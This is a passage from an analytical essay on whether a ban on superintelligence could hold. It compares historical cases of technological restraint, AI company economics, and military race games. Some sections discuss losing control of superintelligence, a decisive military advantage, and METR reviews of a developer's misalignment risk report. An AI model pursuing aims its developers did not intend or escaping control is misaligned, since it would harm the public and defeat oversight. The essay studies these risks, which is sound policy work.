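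| Nuclear power | High where it is affordable | Small | Billions of dollars per reactor; dozens of countries | Very high | Coal, gas, wind, imports | No | Some countries refuse it; record output in 2025 |
| Human cloning | Low | None | Moderate; several countries | Low | Fertility treatment | Mostly, through separate national laws | No credible case |
| Heritable genome editing | Low so far | Small and slow to arrive | Cheap; many laboratories | Low | Other fertility treatments | Partly | Three edited children; startups interested |
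| Mirror bacteria | Very low | None | Perhaps $500 million or more; nobody able yet | Uncertain | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Apparently | Research seems to have stopped |
| Frontier AI, 2023–2026 | Very high | Large | Hundreds of billions of dollars; a few companies | Data centers visible, their purpose less so | Older models | No | Short pauses by one company |

### Where restraint held

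Restraint was easiest where the builder had little to gain, or where people could get most of the benefit another way. Infertile couples, for example, have ordinary fertility treatment, and Austrians could burn gas. It was also easier where the builders came to fear the result, as the biologists who had hoped to make mirror bacteria did. Restraint failed fastest with the bombs, because each superpower expected to lose whatever the other gained.

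Two cases fit this pattern badly. The Soviet Union built an enormous biological arsenal even though it already had nuclear weapons, which could do most of what biological weapons could, so a substitute helps only if the people in charge see it as one. The hydrogen bomb was built despite fear of it. The scientists who advised against it hoped the world would never see one, but the decision was Truman's, and he was more worried about a Soviet bomb. The biologists could stop work on mirror bacteria themselves because no president was asking for them.

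There are also too few cases to tell which features matter most. Human cloning was dangerous, of little use to most people and easy to do without, and any of these might explain why nobody has done it.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is more confident. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its argument that nuclear energy was easy to restrain because other fuels work about as well. The company argues that the "true test" is a technology that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons, and that efforts to prevent such a technology will fail if it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. The table is consistent with this, but the atomic and hydrogen bombs are thin evidence for a general law because they are barely two separate cases. The same two rivals were the first to build both, within about ten years, and they never discussed a joint ban on the hydrogen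 bomb.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, also studied bans that worked poorly, such as American export controls on encryption in the 1990s. He concludes that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. The opposite conditions tend to make bans fail. Frontier AI in 2026 still needs large and visible infrastructure, but the incentives to develop it are strong and many parties are involved. Sandberg adds that none of the bans he studied was completely effective. Many were still useful, but a ban on superintelligence might have to be completely effective.

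### Wider collections of cases

Other writers have collected many more examples. In December 2022 Grace listed ten kinds of technology, some of them whole fields, that she guessed had substantial economic value. Concerns about safety or ethics seemed to have drastically slowed research or adoption in each. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

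Grace also points out that valuable technologies can arrive slowly even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are "feebler than commonly thought". The delay shows that value alone doesn't make a technology arrive quickly, but since penicillin did arrive, it isn't evidence against the claim that valuable technologies arrive eventually.

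AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, set a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This test excludes cases where people held back to protect themselves, which may be the most relevant motive for superintelligence.

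As of October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases and eleven uninvestigated candidates. The three included nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that not using these trials during the covid pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

The third case, geoengineering, is the most interesting for the inevitability objection. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). By mid-century the benefits might reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide, and at least tens of billions for a large country. On those figures a large country would profit even if it paid the whole cost, yet none had done it. Most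 climate scientists opposed the research, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments, so nobody knew whether the method was safe.

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Restricting the use of a technology also slows its development, because builders get less practice and costs stay high. But norms among scientists can depend on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

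Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was strongly tempted. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from a technology even if the people deciding whether to pursue it could have captured only a small part of that. A covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it. He expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than the builders of reactors or the sponsors of geoengineering could, but he is unsure how AI compares with drug development. If he is right about reactors and geoengineering, forgoing superintelligence would be harder than those two cases suggest. Geoengineering may also become more tempting, since he expects the costs of warming to rise well above their current level.

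Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled the largest collection, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, and governments dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered.

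Maas found that people had restrained themselves more often than their contemporaries would have predicted, or than their interests would suggest. But the reasons varied. Sometimes people thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and sometimes its supporters lost a bureaucratic fight. Genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion seemed to be the reason in only a few cases. Maas also warned that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier, such as a long period of development with nothing profitable to sell. This difference is even clearer in 2026, when companies pay for the next model partly by selling the current one.

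Most entries in these collections are technologies that people slowed, not ones they went without. Many countries still use nuclear power, and researchers ran at least 60 human challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. People who hold the inevitability objection can accept all such cases, because they already grant that restraint causes delay. Some entries were never built, such as the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, but that bomb would have added little, since much smaller ones could already destroy a city. The best candidates for technologies people went without are human cloning, which few people want, and geoengineering, whose benefits nobody could keep to themselves.

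### Forgotten cases and favorable ones

The historical record probably makes restraint look rarer than it was. As Maas points out in *Paths Untaken*, people remember new weapons and failed treaties, while proposals that nobody carried out end up in footnotes. Suppose people built 70 out of 100 tempting technologies and turned down 30. If historians remember 90 percent of those they built but only 20 percent of those they turned down, the record will contain 63 of the first kind and 6 of the second. People will then appear to have built 91 percent of tempting technologies rather than 70 percent.

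The cases historians remember also need evidence about what the people involved believed at the time. After a government abandons a weapon, historians may assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the government would have raced to build it if it had expected the weapon to work. That is true in some cases but not in others.

Advocates of restraint introduce the opposite bias, because they look for examples of it. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* presents such examples as "existence proofs", though it concedes that the analogies are imperfect. An existence proof is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but a list of successes can't show how often it happens, because it omits the technologies that people failed to restrain. The collections also overlap, and Grace credits Maas's spreadsheet with partly inspiring her list, so an example that appears in both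 may not have been checked independently.

Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Maas includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, but Japanese farmers owned guns throughout the period. Korzekwa writes that safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build, which is much more than studies of construction costs support. A fairer test, which none of the three collections uses, would start with technologies that experts at some past date thought feasible and valuable, and count how many exist today.

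### The reply that nobody has built it yet

Someone who believes in inevitability can answer the examples of human cloning and geoengineering by saying that nobody has done them *yet*. No historical case can refute this reply, because it sets no deadline. For example, the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, and a determinist can say that carts came in the end. Drago makes this complaint about Mechanize's argument and calls such a claim unfalsifiable.

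He accuses the company of a second evasion, judging a technology's importance by whether people built it. On this reasoning, any technology people went without can't have offered a decisive advantage. Maas's later essay *No True Scotland* describes a third, dismissing awkward examples because they come from societies that were not "true" technological civilizations. A modern AI company does differ from a premodern kingdom, and some cases deserve less weight for that reason. But people who defend a theory by discarding every counterexample as it comes up are no longer learning from history.

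History can't refute the claim that somebody will build superintelligence one day, but the claim may still be true. Competition between countries, or the steady fall in the cost of computing, could be a good reason to believe it. Supporting the claim would require evidence about those mechanisms, because the number of technologies people have already built can't establish a claim about all future time. Supporters of a permanent ban have a similar problem, since no record of past bans could show that one will last forever.

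A time limit, like the one in Borretti's term "n-inevitable", makes the claim testable. For example, the claim could be that somebody will build any technology within 50 years of its becoming feasible and valuable. The atomic bomb fits, because the United States built one within seven years of the discovery of fission. Human cloning could become a counterexample in 2046 if the 50 years began with Dolly the sheep, or in 2068 if they began with the cloned monkeys. Geoengineering, which scientists proposed in 1974, has already passed the limit, unless one argues that it was not yet feasible then. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to decide when the 50 years begin, and what counts as valuable, before looking at the result.

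The time limit also affects whether a ban counts as a success. Sandberg lists Canada's margarine ban among the less successful ones, but it lasted from 1886 to 1949, except from 1917 to 1923, during a butter shortage. It failed as a permanent ban, yet a prediction in 1886 that it would be permanently lifted within 50 years would have been wrong.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, states that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this helps in judging whether a pause could last 100 years, but that there is much less evidence about 1,000 years. Even 50 years is generous, because one of his main examples is nuclear power, and China and other countries kept building reactors.

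### The presumption in favor of progress

Some people instead oppose a ban because new technology has made most people far richer and healthier since the Industrial Revolution, and they think there should be a strong presumption against stopping any of it. The collections of restrained technologies partly support this view. Strep A killed people for decades while regulators blocked vaccine trials, and AI Impacts estimates that the lack of challenge trials led to 100,000 to 1 million deaths during the covid pandemic.

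This claim is about whether people should stop technologies, not whether they can. Advice not to stop technologies would be pointless if nobody could stop them, and the deaths from delayed vaccines are evidence that restraint had an effect. A critic can consistently say that a ban on superintelligence would do great harm for 50 years and then collapse. But the harm and the collapse need separate arguments, and the benefits of past technology are evidence only about the harm.

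The presumption also doesn't require people to accept every technology. Grace argues that somebody who loves technology should be choosy about it, and that keeping world-destroying AI out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than keeping out radioactive toothpaste. Her comparison will persuade only those who already think superintelligence would probably be a disaster. For everyone else, the good record of past technology is a reason to ask for strong evidence of danger before supporting a ban.

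## The economic value of superintelligence

Korzekwa doubted that the technologies people turned down had strongly tempted anyone. AI companies plainly are tempted, and the sums they spend and expect to earn are larger than in any earlier case of restraint. Amodei's "glittering prize" argument is that nobody can be expected to give up so much. But most of the figures people cite do not measure the temptation to break a ban, and a system might be worth nothing to a builder who cannot control it.

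### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of them to data centers. Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

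Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to cover the $895 billion. That sum is about 25 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was roughly $35 billion in today's money.

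Amodei bases his estimate of trillions of dollars a year on the value of the world's labor, which he puts at about $60 trillion a year in a footnote to his January essay. A company that did the same work for 20 percent of what people charge, and won a quarter of the market, would earn 5 percent of the total, or $3 trillion. That is about 44 times Anthropic's current revenue. Amodei thinks the estimate is cautious, because cheaper labor would increase demand. But he assumes the company could keep charging a fifth of a human wage, and competitors with similar systems might push the price down toward the cost of computing.

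### What full automation would do to growth

Amodei suggests that powerful AI could make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied when something like that could happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Normally, adding machines brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do every task, that limit would disappear and output would be proportional to capital:

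Y = AK

Here Y is a year's output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, a share d of the capital wears out each year, and A stays constant, the economy grows at the rate sA − d.

Suppose each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by about 3.3 percent a year. If each dollar of capital produced twice as much, growth would rise to nearly 12 percent. Full automation therefore produces Amodei's growth rates only if machines also become much more productive, as they might if AI took over research. If their productivity kept rising, growth would keep accelerating.

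The model also assumes that machines can do everything. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, however good the machines are. Once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. A tenfold increase would still be enormous.

Anthropic's *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives a shorter-term forecast with less extreme assumptions. It projects American GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion in a modest scenario, $36.34 trillion in a substantial one and $44.44 trillion in an extreme one. The extreme scenario implies growth of about 9 percent a year from 2026. It assumes rapid technical progress and rapid adoption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*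 (2026). Anthropic benefits when investors expect a lot from AI, but its modest scenario puts GDP less than 2 percent above the forecast without AI. The range is too wide to settle how much a country would lose by restricting AI.

### Four meanings of value

People who argue that superintelligence is too valuable to forgo may have any of four quantities in mind:

- what it would be worth to society
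- what its builder could capture, by selling it or in some other way
- what the builder expects to capture, given the chance of failure
- how much more the builder expects from superintelligence than from the AI that a ban would still permit.

An example shows how much the value of superintelligence to society can differ from a company's gain from building it. Suppose superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion a year to society, and the company that built it could collect 5 percent of that. The company thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping the system under control, and expects to lose its whole business if it fails. It already earns $400 billion a year from AI that the ban allows, and it has no other costs.

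| Quantity | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Value to society | $10 trillion |
| Value the company captures if it succeeds | $500 billion |
| Value the company expects | $450 billion |
| Expected gain over permitted AI | $50 billion |

Only the last amount is the company's incentive to break the ban, because the company would earn the other $400 billion by obeying. That incentive is half a percent of the value to society. If breaking the ban carried a one-in-nine chance of getting caught and losing the whole business, the company would gain nothing on average.

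The larger figures can change without affecting the temptation to break the ban. If superintelligence were worth $20 trillion to society but competition halved the company's share, the company would still expect to gain $50 billion by breaking the ban. But a modest loss of confidence could remove the temptation. The company would break even if it put its chance of keeping control at 80 percent. At 70 percent, it would expect $350 billion from superintelligence and would do better by obeying the ban.

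In this example, a new company with no permitted business would be most tempted to break the ban, because it would weigh the $450 billion against nothing rather than against $400 billion. A ban that left the existing AI companies with a profitable business would give them a reason to comply, but outsiders would need stronger deterrents.

### How much a builder could capture

The gap between society's gain and the builder's is large in practice too. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. That is what Anthropic would earn if it were paid for all the work that AI models could do. The company reportedly hopes for annual sales of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade, which is less than 1 percent of that market. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist,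 told Nolan that cheaper models built on open-source systems could easily reduce Anthropic's share. Price cuts and discounts already cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, estimated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify its rumored stock market value of $2 trillion. Assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30 percent and a 10 percent cost of capital, he found that it would need about $1.2 trillion a year if the AI market matured in ten years, or close to $2 trillion if it took 15. Investors who pay that price expect Anthropic to capture a great deal of value, though only a small part of what AI might be worth to everyone.

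By AI Impacts' estimate, geoengineering could be worth about as much to the world as Amodei expects AI to earn, so people have held back from a technology of comparable value to society. But no company could charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, whereas AI companies charge for the use of their models. The developer of superintelligence could probably earn more from it than anyone could have earned from any technology forgone so far.

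A government could capture more of AI's value than a company could. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, American output in 2030 is nearly $11 trillion a year higher than without AI. A government that collected a quarter of that in taxes would gain about $2.7 trillion a year, and its citizens would keep much of the rest. Competition between AI companies reduces each company's profits, but it would not reduce the government's gain in the same way. So the small share of AI's value that companies capture is less reassuring if the likely defector from a ban is a state, which would also be thinking about its military rivals.

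### How much a ban would leave

Nearly all AI revenue so far comes from systems that fall short of superintelligence. Amodei's $60 trillion is also the value of work that people do now, so an AI system as good as a capable human could do it. If a ban covered only systems far beyond the best humans, companies could still pursue most of that market. The Sanders-Casar bill sets its threshold at human level, so it would keep companies from pursuing much of it.

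The legal threshold affects how tempting it is to break a ban, as well as how hard the ban is to enforce. A higher threshold lets companies earn more legally, so they gain less by cheating, but it also narrows the margin of safety by letting them work closer to superintelligence.

Even with a high threshold, the reward could be large. A superintelligence might invent things that no team of human-level systems could, or invent them decades sooner. In the growth model, A would then rise much faster. Anthropic seems to expect most from systems that improve themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would build better AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

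A company that fears losing its customers to a better product has a strong reason to build that product first. But if a ban worked, its rivals could not sell that product either, so part of the value that Anthropic sees in self-improving AI would disappear. Companies' spending under competition can therefore overstate how much they would lose if nobody had superintelligence.

### Would an uncontrollable system be worth anything?

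Grace challenges the idea that economic forces push people toward dangerous AI. She compares such AI to a machine that sprays filth in its owner's eyes. Nobody builds one, although anyone could, and no treaty is needed to prevent it. She argues that if a certain kind of AI would harm its creators far more than it benefited them, it is at least as useless as that machine. People might still build it by mistake, but no "deep economic force" would be pulling them. She also points out that the whole world manages not to eat sand, which only requires people to be sane enough to see that they would not enjoy it.

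Borretti makes a similar point, that humans would not receive the gains, in reply to people who compare superintelligence to a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. He also thinks that once machines do all the work, ordinary people lose their power even if the machines obey someone. This second argument is about the value to society and does not remove the builder's motive, because a company or government that kept control of the machines might do very well while everyone else became dispensable.

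The reply therefore works to the extent that builders expect to lose control. In the example above, superintelligence was worth less than nothing to a company that put its chance of keeping control below 80 percent, even though superintelligence would still be worth $10 trillion to society if all went well. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI's value makes a ban impossible, because AI has that value only if all goes well.

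### Overconfidence and early gains

Grace concedes that builders may be wrong about the danger, or may profit before the harm occurs. Both are likely enough to weaken her argument considerably.

If several companies or countries could build superintelligence, whether anyone does depends on the most optimistic of them. Nine builders might stop because they correctly conclude that they would lose control of it, but a tenth that was sure of its methods could still go ahead. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It gets worse as the number of capable builders grows, even if their average opinion is accurate. People who choose to work on superintelligence are also likely to be more hopeful about it than people who refuse.

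Even a certain disaster can look profitable if it is far enough away. Suppose the company in the example knew that it would lose control eventually, but could earn $500 billion a year until then instead of $400 billion a year indefinitely. If it discounted future income by 10 percent a year, the higher income would be worth more as long as the disaster was more than about 17 years away. This calculation counts only the lost income and ignores the chance that the executives would die in the disaster. But some of them might expect to retire first, or to find a solution in time. Grace mentions that some researchers are also strongly motivated by a chance of scientific success.

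Anthropic keeps building AI that it believes could be dangerous, which shows that knowing about a danger does not necessarily stop a developer. The company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the warnings some of the most extreme in the history of stock market listings. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Amodei's essays are better evidence, and in them he takes the danger seriously but thinks the odds of overcoming it are good.

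Nobody can yet prove him right or wrong. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models as of July posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report.

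Limited capability is the one protection that would not apply to a superintelligence. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that this protection is already weakening. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

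This uncertainty allows builders to be optimistic. Grace's comparison applies to AI that would harm its creators "according to our best understanding", but experts have no shared understanding of superintelligence. If a company puts its chance of keeping control at 90 percent and its critics put it at 50 percent, neither side can prove its estimate. Better evidence of danger would lower builders' expectations, much as the mirror biologists lost interest in their goal after studying it more closely. But learning how to keep a superintelligence obedient would raise those expectations, weaken one reason for a ban and increase the temptation to break it.

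### Lobbying and regulation

Current profits can also prevent a ban from starting. Amodei blames the money in AI for the failure of even modest proposals, such as tighter limits on chip exports. He worries that data center construction supports so much of America's economic growth that it ties the government's political interests to the industry's financial ones. Damodaran cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for about 1 percentage point of America's 2.5 percent annual growth in 2024 and 2025. A president who stopped the construction would risk being blamed for a recession.

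Borretti thinks AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. That was hard to believe by late 2026, when Anthropic alone had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But the industry is not united in its lobbying. Amodei complained that he could not get rules he wanted, and by September the heads of several leading companies had backed a slower pace of AI development. Their suppliers and shareholders may be harder to persuade. Nvidia would lose sales if AI companies stopped training larger models, and anyone who bought Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation would need the company's revenue to multiply.

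Those companies would not necessarily lose their present income under a ban. They could keep selling their existing models and save the cost of training larger ones. Whether investors would accept this depends on whether permitted AI can earn enough to justify their investment. Each new commitment to build data centers raises the amount it would have to earn, so opposition to a ban is likely to grow while governments wait.

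The economic value of AI attracts opponents as well as investors. Damodaran observes that the scenarios with the biggest market for AI are also those in which the most people lose their jobs, including well-paid jobs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, owners of capital receive a larger share of output than workers do. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, writes that displaced employees may have to retrain for jobs such as electrician and nurse. People who lose a profession can vote, and they would far outnumber the large shareholders in AI companies. The public may also resent bearing risks that only investors hear about in detail. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the dangers to everyone else.

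Not all of this anger is support for a ban. Damodaran expects it to produce wealth taxes, restrictions on the use of data, and rules that protect jobs or make employers keep paying the people they replace. These measures would make AI less profitable, which would reduce the temptation somewhat. But most of them would divide the gains from AI rather than forgo them, and a government that relied on taxes from AI would have a new reason to keep the industry growing.

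## The military value of superintelligence and the pressure to race

A company would break a ban on superintelligence mainly for money, but a government might break one because it feared what a rival would do with the technology. Some strategists think the first country to build a superintelligence could disarm all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. If they are right, the competition Dafoe describes would be harsher than ever, because a country that fell behind might never catch up. But a system able to defeat every army would also endanger the country that built it.

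### A decisive advantage

A country has a decisive advantage if its rivals could not resist it even by joining forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might provide one, and distinguishes two degrees of superiority. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and the other two have run technology companies. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's critical infrastructure, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by using AI to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher or to run an impenetrable missile defense.

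Hendrycks and his co-authors see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention. AI could also speed up AI research, so a small lead could grow. Suppose one country's AI learns to do AI research by itself and makes progress ten times as fast as before. If a rival reaches that point a year later, the leader will already have made ten years of progress at the old pace. Weapons can change enormously in that time, as American ones did between Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954.

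According to LawAI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the leader gains a decisive advantage only if it can escape nuclear retaliation. Its military power must also grow very fast, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement.

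Both conditions are doubtful. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spies to wipe out any lead. They also report that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. LawAI is unsure whether Aschenbrenner is right. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment for International Peace researchers say deterrence will "probably" survive. An attacker would have to find nearly every weapon, since one missed submarine could destroy several cities.

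The doubters have the better case on present evidence, but governments will have to decide before anyone can be sure. A leader may be unwilling to tolerate even a one-in-ten chance that a rival's AI could disarm the country.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to build its own first or try to stop the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend threatening to stop the rival. They argue that a superintelligence would endanger other countries whether or not its builder kept control of it. They therefore expect the great powers to sabotage any project that comes close to building one, and they call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

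The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or insiders could then quietly spoil the training of its AI. If that failed, the country could openly attack data centers or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Burying a data center would give limited protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers could still reach it.

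If this worked, the fear that usually drives an arms race would help to prevent one, without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to work, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. This is a good objection to a ban without inspectors or penalties, but a ban could include both, and countries could threaten sabotage to enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want a permanent ban, however. They say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and expect countries to use it to agree on safer ways of building more capable AI.

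*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could not plausibly halt AI permanently and might lead to war. The risk of war would be greatest if developers learned to keep hackers out, because rivals could then stop them only with missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, but by then there might be little time left to act.

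Deterrence also depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* first examines the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. A government that believed this would have as strong a reason to build its own superintelligence as to bomb an American data center.

### When it pays to build

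*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are describing a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by building, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Grace used some simple games to show that the AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

In her games, building costs 1. If only one side builds, it takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there may also be a disaster that costs each side 10, and then nobody takes anything. Grace compared no risk of disaster, certain disaster and a 50 percent risk, but the same payoffs work for any probability p. A side that builds alone pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p:

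−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p

The table gives one side's average payoff. If both sides build, neither takes anything from the other, so each gets −1 − 10p. A side that doesn't build while its rival does loses 10, whether the rival succeeds or causes a disaster.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If the rival holds back, building is better when 9 − 20p is greater than 0, which means p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is greater than −10, which means p is below 0.9. This gives three ranges:

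- Below 0.45, each side builds whatever the other does.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side wants to do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.
- Above 0.9, neither side builds, even if it expects the other to.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. The same rivalry can produce three different games, depending on how great the danger is, and this matters more than the thresholds.

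She also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to the rival, counting each as a loss of 10. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than defeat. If a disaster counted as a loss of 100, the payoff from building alone would be 9 − 110p, and the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 8 percent instead of 45 percent. The upper threshold would stay at 90 percent. In this game a second builder adds no danger, so a side that expects its rival to build can't make a disaster less likely by holding back.

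Each side acts on its own estimate of p, and the estimates may differ. Suppose American leaders put the risk at 20 percent and Chinese leaders put it at 60 percent. With Grace's original numbers, the Americans will build whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer that nobody build, but they will build too if they expect the Americans to.

In a stag hunt, the decision also depends on trust. If p is the risk of disaster and q is the probability a side gives to its rival holding back, it should hold back when q is greater than 0.9/p − 1. At a 50 percent risk, it has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back. At a 75 percent risk, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Inspections can therefore be less reliable when superintelligence seems more dangerous and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

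Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model and reached a similar conclusion. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, and they vary how bad that would be. In one version, two evenly matched countries compete for a winner-take-all prize. According to their formulas, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

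Roussel and colleagues also found that when a cautious leader pauses, a country that is behind may race because it has a chance to overtake. This suggests that the country most likely to break a ban is one that is behind but close enough to catch up. However, they modeled pauses, in which one country eventually wins the race safely even when both hold back. A permanent ban would rule out that win, so countries would have less reason to accept it than the model implies.

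### When there are more than two builders

Two-player games leave out smaller powers and latecomers. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), any number of teams can race, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Let n be the number of teams and μ the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they don't mind losing to one another, to 1, if losing is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable any of them is, the chance of disaster is

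1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the teams' enmity is only half as strong, the chance falls to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

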